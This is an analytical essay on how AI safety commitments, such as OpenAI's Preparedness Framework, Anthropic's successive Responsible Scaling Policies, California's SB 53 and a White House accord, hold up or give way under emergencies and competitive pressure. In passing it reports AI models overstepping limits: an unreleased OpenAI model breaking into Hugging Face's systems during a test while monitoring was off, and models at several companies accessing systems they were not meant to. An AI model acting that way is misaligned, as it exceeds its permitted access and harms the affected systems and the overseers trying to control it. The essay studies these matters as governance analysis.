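# Making AI governance commitments survive emergencies

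## How emergencies undo commitments

AI governance commitments are promises and rules with which AI companies and governments bind their own later conduct. Companies have promised to stop developing models that prove too dangerous and to refuse certain military uses. Governments have limited sales of advanced chips and set up bodies to test new models. These commitments matter most when they become hard to keep, and they tend to be hardest to keep in an emergency, a sudden, serious threat that someone offers as a reason to depart from the ordinary rules. Whether the threat is real is a separate question from who may declare it. This problem has a long history in constitutional law, central banking and treaties. AI companies and their regulators have dealt with it for only a few years, though one company faced a fairly clear-cut case in the summer of 2026.

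OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company will do as its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) become dangerous. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level of cyber capability if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI undertook to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls to match. This commitment applied from 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Some weeks earlier, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting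 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed down. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, held back its largest planned training run, and took on monitoring that uses roughly 20% of the computing power it watches over. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. The model was out by 4 September, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026).

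It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as required by the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model over cyber concerns. On a strict reading, though, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August, because the 2025 text had left the Critical standard to be written later. OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest. On a looser reading, the new controls were the missing standard, and the duty to halt lapsed wherever they were in place. The wording allows both readings, and OpenAI itself chose between them. Eleven days after the finding, it also announced that it would revise the framework.

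### The commitments at issue

The *Preparedness Framework* is an example of a safety framework, a company's published policy that ties dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. In 2024, sixteen companies announced that they would write one and pledged, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they usually include some form of internal and external oversight and a procedure for updating the policy.

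Company charters are legally firmer. A charter is the founding document that sets out a company's purpose and who governs it. It can require directors to weigh a public purpose against profit, or give a board or trust powers that ordinary shareholders lack. Compute controls are legal or technical limits on who can obtain or use advanced AI chips. They bind chip sellers and buyers, but the government makes the commitment, which is to keep the limits in place even when it would benefit from lifting them. An oversight body is a board, trust, court, regulator or evaluator with power to check the decision-maker, and the commitment is not to interfere with that power.

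Many of these commitments, especially safety frameworks, are conditional. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, calls them if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or development until they are. The primer's main example is the ability to coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model can do this may release it only in a form from which a determined user could not extract the coaching, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can meet neither condition should not even keep the model. Because tests are imprecise, the requirement can take effect when a model comes near the dangerous capability, which leaves a margin for error.

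This form of commitment is attractive because people who expect such models next year can sign the same text as people who think they will never arrive. Its weak point is the condition, because according to the primer, probably nobody will ever be able to fully rule out that a given model has the capability in question. Taken literally, a "cannot rule out" condition would therefore trigger the safeguards for every model, so in practice the developer decides how much doubt is enough.

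### Six ways a commitment gives way

The plainest way to undo a commitment is open breach, in which its maker disobeys a rule that still stands and applies. Even then, the consequences can be slow. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, found Iran in breach only in June 2025, years after the underlying violations.

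A suspension temporarily sets a rule aside while the rule formally remains in force. A well-drafted rule may provide for this through an escape clause, which permits departure under conditions stated in advance. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests an escape clause that would let an AI company stop complying if a rival outside the system came close to building more capable models. A derogation is a limited departure that the holder of a legal duty formally declares under such a clause. A sunset is a date on which a power or exception ends unless someone renews it, which prevents a suspension from becoming permanent through neglect.

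Amendment changes a rule through the rule's own procedure, so no breach occurs. The usual defence is entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote. Company safety frameworks have almost no entrenchment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tracked updates and found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear reason, though others explained their changes, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. Some of the unexplained changes may reflect honest learning about badly set thresholds, but outsiders cannot tell which ones without a log of reasons.

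Reinterpretation narrows what a commitment covers without changing its text. Elon Musk's company xAI had published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to the Model Republic newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding.

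A commitment can also expire, or a party may withdraw by giving the required notice. Any party can leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, and North Korea used this provision in 2003. Rules that rest on one official's signature are especially short-lived. A 2023 US executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but that requirement ended when the presidency changed hands. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats this reversal as a standing obstacle to cooperation that has to last for decades.

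Under capture, a rule keeps its wording and force, but the body that should apply it falls under the influence of those it checks, or loses the staff, mandate or independence to act. Milder forms of weakening are easier to document than outright capture. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, has no statutory basis, and Rost counts two changes of mandate in its first fifteen months. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

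Someone who wants out of a commitment can usually find a less visible way than breaking it. Critics can point to the sentence that a breach violates, but after an amendment or a new reading of an old clause, the company can say, often correctly, that it has followed its policy.

### Emergencies the drafters had in mind, and others

Some emergencies are the kind a rule was written to handle. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, and when Astra came near the Critical threshold, departing from the framework would have removed its protection just as the danger it addressed appeared. People can still use such an emergency to argue for departing from the rule. OpenAI wrote in its August announcement that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, which is a reason to finish and release such a model quickly.

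Some emergencies are unrelated to the danger a rule guards against but make the rule harder to keep. In a war, an army may want a model without its restrictions. A financial crisis may leave a company unable to go three months without releasing a new product. The model is as dangerous as before, so anyone who wants to override the rule has to argue that something else now matters more.

A rival's lead is an intermediate case. It means a company that pauses will lose more customers and staff. It may also make the pause less useful, because holding back a model prevents less harm if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous one with weaker protections. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards in that situation, provided it announces the change publicly and meets other conditions. If the rival is ahead but has released nothing dangerous, the only added argument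 against pausing is the loss of customers and staff. Companies can easily confuse the two situations in the middle of a race.

### Why a promise worth making goes unkept

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which means that a promise can be worth making today but not worth keeping when the time comes. A small example with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a company can promise to pause training whenever a model crosses a danger threshold. If regulators, customers and rivals believe the promise, it brings the company goodwill and lighter regulation worth 10. In nine cases out of ten, pausing costs 2. In the tenth there is an emergency, such as a war or a rival about to take the market, and pausing costs 30. The average cost is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8, which is less than 10, so the company should make the promise even after accounting for the emergency.

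When the threshold is crossed, the company already has the goodwill from making the commitment. It now compares what it would lose by pausing with the override cost, which is the legal, financial or political consequences of departing from the rule.

| Override cost | Ordinary case (pausing costs 2) | Emergency (pausing costs 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| 10 | Pauses | Breaks the promise |
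| 40 | Pauses | Pauses |
| 0, because the company has declared an emergency | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |

If overriding the promise costs the company 1, it never pauses. Outsiders can work this out, so they don't believe the promise and the company doesn't get the 10 that a credible one would bring. If overriding costs 40, the company always pauses, at an average cost of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8, and comes out 5.2 ahead. If overriding costs 10, it pauses except in the emergency. If outsiders then value the promise at 9, because it holds nine times in ten, the company's average cost is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. It comes out 6.2 ahead, so, left to itself, it would choose the promise that it breaks in an emergency.

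The last row of the table describes a badly built escape clause, in which the override cost disappears in an emergency and the company alone decides when there is one. The company loses nothing by declaring an emergency and at least 2 by not declaring one, so it declares one every time, including the nine times out of ten when nothing unusual has happened. In practice the company loses some credibility from a false alarm, but the result is the same as long as that loss is less than 2.

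The arithmetic so far leaves out the people the rule protects. If pausing in the emergency would spare the public a harm of 5, the company is right to override, because a pause would cost it 30, but if the harm is 50, overriding is wrong. (This counts the company's whole loss as a loss to society, which favors the company, since part of that loss is a rival's gain.) With an override cost of 10 the company overrides in both situations, and with 40 it pauses in both, so either figure produces one mistake. An override cost equal to the harm would lead the company to override when the harm is 5 and pause when it is 50. Setting that cost requires someone to estimate the harm during the emergency, and the company is a poor choice because it stands to lose 30 by pausing.

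Raising the override cost is a way of limiting one's own options. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can gain by doing this, provided others believe the limit. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which takes up Schelling's point, lists the weaknesses of the ordinary tools. Contracts cannot cover every situation and are expensive to enforce, and reputation works only if others can see what the promiser does and the promiser cares about the long run. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States might assure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI against them, separates measures that make breaking a promise costly from measures that make it difficult or impossible. Removing the option altogether makes the most believable promise, but it amounts to an unlimited override cost, so it repeats the mistake of the 40 whenever the harm is only 5.

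Several authors expect voluntary promises by AI companies to stay easy to override. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that even a well-intentioned company cannot credibly promise to maintain its safety standards without outside enforcement, because shareholders will press it to cut corners. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) uses a model to predict that voluntary pauses on building more capable AI will either never happen or soon collapse. A verifiable pause of a year or more by the major developers would count against that prediction. OpenAI's two-week pause, and the somewhat longer wait for its largest run, fell far short of that. They are weak evidence either way, because the company was pausing to install safeguards and had never promised to stay stopped once it had them.

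### Four questions for any commitment

The last row of the table shows why the first question to ask is who declares the emergency. For Astra, OpenAI declares it, based on its own tests and outside experts' assessments.

If employees report a violation, the framework provides for an internal investigation and "corrective action." It sets no fine, and the consequences of breaking it would have been mostly reputational.

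A suspension with no end date can become an amendment that nobody adopted. At OpenAI, the exceptional measure was the pause itself, which had no fixed length. The company lifted it run by run as it judged its new controls to be in place.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra, but the framework gave none of them a veto.

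## Company safety frameworks and their clauses for emergencies and rivals

OpenAI had to decide what a sentence in its framework meant after the danger had arrived, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has more often changed the wording beforehand. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and the ninth version has been in force since July 2026. The old versions are still on its website, so anyone can trace how the company has handled the awkward question of what happens to any such promise if a rival does not make the same one.

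### The 2023 and 2024 versions

Anthropic's policy originally grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each tied to what a model could do. ASL-3, for example, mainly protects against people with modest resources using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protections.

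The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had one exception, which Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help with the defence. Anthropic also undertook to consult governments first and to make its case in public as far as it could. Very few commercial situations would qualify, and a competitor that was merely ahead or careless would not be enough.

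Anthropic widened the clause in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent protections was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was on track to do so. This meant Anthropic could act on a forecast, the other developer no longer had to be malicious, and catastrophe no longer had to be close. In return, Anthropic promised to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. It would do this lobbying while it lowered its safeguards, whereas the 2023 clause had required it to talk to governments first. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic let many readers believe its promise to pause was firmer than it was.

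Anthropic says that by early 2026 it had met no situation that called for the clause. It adjusted its commitments by amending the policy instead. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records that in the first year it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The 2024 version extended the deadline to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it rewrote a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Previously, the exemption covered only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. There may have been good technical reasons for the change, but it eased a requirement in the same month the company had to start meeting it.

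### The rewrite of February 2026

By the winter of 2025–26, the thresholds had become hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended.

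The threshold for automated AI research was just as unclear. The policy set it at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to write an "affirmative case", a reasoned argument that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. The company conceded that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Fourteen days later it issued version 3.0, which replaced the threshold with one from the next tier up in the old policy, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

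Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sorts safeguards into two columns, one for measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do and one for measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures. The old policy included protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from state-backed hackers in Anthropic's own next tier of safeguards. The new policy makes this a recommendation to the industry. It also drops the language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable.

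Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. It still commits to ASL-3 regardless of what competitors do. It also keeps a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance, a channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly yearly outside check on whether the company followed its own procedures. The board still approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

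The rewrite also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, and removed a mention of cyber operations, which the old policy had only marked for further assessment. Anthropic didn't explain the changes in the new text, but Williams and Freund guess that it had come to see catastrophe from these sources as unlikely. Six months later, a model's hacking ability led OpenAI to slow its largest training run, which shows that a framework that lists dangers in advance can omit the one that arises first.

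Anthropic replaced the old ladder with new reporting duties. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, giving an overall judgement of the danger from its models and its reasons for continuing. The reports also cover models used only inside the company, if these pose significant extra risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out a chain of numbered claims about misaligned models, estimates how likely each is to hold, and includes a section on the argument's limitations. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to show a report to outside reviewers only if it covered models able to speed up AI research dramatically and Anthropic had also withheld important information from the public.

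Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it calls "not hard commitments". One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Soft goals can apparently get a company to act when the work is feasible and no competitor gains from it.

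The old escape clause survives as a procedure. If Anthropic wants to justify going ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it has to make that argument in the Risk Report, compare its safeguards with theirs, and describe what it did to alert the public and seek regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve an ordinary report by themselves, but a report that relies heavily on this argument also needs explicit approval from the board and the trust. This is an improvement on the 2024 footnote in terms of who declares the emergency.

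The remaining promise to delay is in an appendix about competitors and covers two situations. If Anthropic has built or will imminently build a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Under a further clause, if a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

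Both duties to delay depend on evidence about companies that keep much of their work secret. The old policy required Anthropic to have a reason to lower its safeguards, so they stayed in place when it was unsure about its rivals. The new policy lets it proceed when it is unsure. Williams and Freund make a similar point, that Anthropic used to set a high baseline and reserve the right to lower it, but now sets a lower one and promises to raise it if other companies raise theirs. Neither duty applies in the most likely kind of race, in which several companies are close together and one is careless.

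Later versions made smaller changes. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic said that it was, and always had been, free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the trust power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

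Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a fuller definition of automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

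### Was it ever a commitment?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused to install safeguards while others trained and released models without any, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Many people in the industry share the worry. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

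In a post that accompanied version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach. RAND, a research organisation, had written that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels, which were still undefined, so that they were easy to comply with, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

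Another reason is that a very burdensome duty gives a company a motive not to admit that a model has crossed the threshold that triggers it. The February decision about Opus 4.6 is the kind of case in which this motive could do damage, since the evidence was unclear and a "yes" would have brought the heavier burden. Nothing suggests that Anthropic judged in bad faith, but outsiders had no way to check, and the incentive would have grown with each stronger model. This argument for dropping the duty is only half convincing, because one could keep the duty and let someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

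Critics answer that a promise a company drops when it becomes costly was never a commitment. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had made the pledge look more binding than it was, and a resulting loss of trust in its newer pledges. The record partly supports the critics. Anthropic kept ASL-3, which it said it had put in place at reasonable cost, and gave up the later steps, which it expected to be much more expensive. This closely resembles the earlier example, in which a company pauses when pausing costs 2 but not when it costs 30.

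The change was not a breach, and Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company made it before any threshold forced it to act, followed the policy's own procedure, and published its reasons the same day. They can also say that the collective action argument is about harm to the public as well as cost to the company: if a pause just hands the lead to someone worse, keeping the promise does no good. That holds when a worse rival is about to take the lead, but the 2024 footnote already covered that situation.

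Anthropic's own review contains some evidence in favor of hard requirements. It reports that the old policy worked as a "forcing function", and that the company developed better filters against weapons-related requests because it needed them to comply with ASL-3. If so, a hard requirement produced safety work that good intentions might not have produced as quickly, and removing the requirement at the next level removes some of the pressure to do such work. The Roadmap is meant to supply that pressure instead.

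Williams and Freund write that their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, whereas a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable and defends deployment anyway would provoke much less reaction. They fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken theirs without adopting the added transparency. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that a company which believes only regulation can solve the problem ought to campaign harder for it.

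They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause pledge, since they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They welcome the Risk Reports, especially their coverage of models that the public never sees, and the concrete near-term goals in the Roadmap. They compare three options Anthropic had as the expensive tiers approached. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the pledge and say why, which they prefer.

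A fourth option, missing from the comparison, is to keep both the pledge and the escape clause and have an outside body decide whether the clause applies. Anthropic itself writes that independent third parties should eventually judge developers' safety arguments. It is fair to object that no body had that authority in February 2026, but a company could have named an evaluator and committed to accept its decision.

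### The same clause at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The rival clause in the 2025 text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has more conditions than either of Anthropic's old rival clauses. It applies when another frontier developer has built or released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. A rival that is only on track to reach the threshold does not trigger it. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area if it has rigorously confirmed the rival's actions and judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

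The requirement to stay "more protective" than the rival sets a minimum that falls as the rival's protections weaken. If the least careful developer has hardly any protections, a company could meet the requirement with very few, and several companies with the same clause could all end up only slightly above that developer's level. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether that condition holds.

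Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took a position similar to Anthropic's current one a year earlier. In the February and September 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described certain protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It added that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols, so it would hardly need an escape clause. It did not say how it would determine what others had done, or promise to announce a change made on these grounds.

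| Framework | What about a rival matters | What the company may or must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A clearly bad actor close to causing global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A developer at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, and must press for regulation | Anthropic |
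| Anthropic, 2026 | No rival is close, or all of them have strong safeguards | Must delay until its own case for safety is strong enough | Anthropic; board and trust must approve if it relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, must say so and stay above the rival | OpenAI |
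| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Whether others adopt similar protections | May decline to adopt some of its own protections | Google DeepMind |

Only Anthropic's 2023 clause would have required the company to consult anyone outside it before acting. It is also the clause a company is least likely to use for commercial reasons.

### What California requires when a framework changes

All of these companies can rewrite their frameworks on their own, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets some conditions. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest models. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new text and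 a justification. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

SB 53 therefore makes a voluntary promise legally binding for as long as the promise stands, which none of the frameworks does for itself. But a company may still lawfully withdraw the promise. Nobody approves or assesses its justification, which it may publish after the new text has taken effect. Outsiders do at least get a written reason, which they lacked for some of the weakenings described above. The fine is small compared with the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

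The law also leaves room for a company to decide which document counts. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, and it has published one. Under that arrangement, the legal duties apply to the compliance framework, and Anthropic could rewrite the better-known policy, including its thresholds and promises about rivals, without having to explain the changes to California. Anthropic still gave a full explanation in February.

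### The White House accord

The federal government chose a lighter measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models accessed systems they were not supposed to.

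The signatories agreed on four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

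These are sensible arrangements for finding out whether a company follows its own rules, and the outside auditor goes further than version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which required an outsider to examine the substance of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. But none of the layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, and the accord imposes no new legal requirement or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) and praised the companies for policing themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled. A company that dropped the outside auditor next year would lose some goodwill at the White House, but how much would depend on who was in office and how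 much the administration wanted the company's next model.

### Anthropic's training delay

Two months later, Anthropic took steps that neither the accord nor its own policy required. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) called for legislation to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps the company was taking by itself. It had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing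 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also began an experiment in which, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. In a reply to the essay, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would put off the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so much smaller because delaying one training run sets Anthropic back six weeks on that model alone, while its research on existing models and the work of every other company continue.

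The 14-day wait does better in the same group's model because it applies again to each new generation. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that it would push back superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei would like the whole industry to adopt would push it back by 126 days. Each delay is between two and three times the length of the wait, but even the longer one falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. These figures come from one model of how AI research speeds itself up, and the exact numbers deserve little trust. But the delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

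Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating a slowdown with China. Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, chiefly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

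Although small, the delay counts against the simplest version of the critics' case, which is that a company that gives up its promise to pause will never pause. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic held back anyway, at some sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post about the announcement, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although one day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence of the reason.

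The delay also happened under fairly favorable conditions. By Amodei's account, there was no incident, and Anthropic chose the start date and length itself. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do in the situation the old footnote addressed, where a careless rival is about to overtake it.

The delay did not come from the policy. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic had activated part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A few weeks before the essay, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, much of it thanks to AI. That comes close to the policy's threshold for automated research, though METR's measure is narrower. Crossing the threshold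 would require Anthropic to pursue better security, fuller monitoring and outside review of its Risk Reports. It would require a delay only in the two situations in the appendix, and neither seems to apply while American companies are a few months apart.

So nobody can hold Anthropic to the delay. The company has published no test that its security or alignment must pass before training starts in January, and the executives who will judge whether both are good enough want to train the model. If Anthropic started early, critics could accuse it of changing its mind but not of breaking a rule. Amodei's assurance that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible has the same problem, since the condition is the company's own belief.

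Anthropic can end its delay at will, which matters most to rivals. OpenAI or Google might be willing to slow down if Anthropic reliably did too, but this delay gives them little to rely on. Whether antitrust law lets competitors agree on such things is a separate question. Amodei writes that the company hopes to formalise its steps over time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by mid-January, the month in which the delayed training run could begin. On 2 December, two days after the essay, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text as the current version of its policy.

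## Boards and trusts that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's executives will decide when their delayed training run is safe to start, but they answer to a board, and a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board's members. OpenAI's executives answer to directors whom a nonprofit appoints. Both arrangements exist so that people who don't profit from a decision can overrule those who do. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was reinstated five days later.

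### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. Most directors held no shares, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as a kind of donation. The board would also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, would have no rights to it.

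On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed his co-founder Greg Brockman as chair. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did. By Sunday night the board had appointed its second interim chief executive, and Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI laboratory there, with jobs for any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept that offer unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

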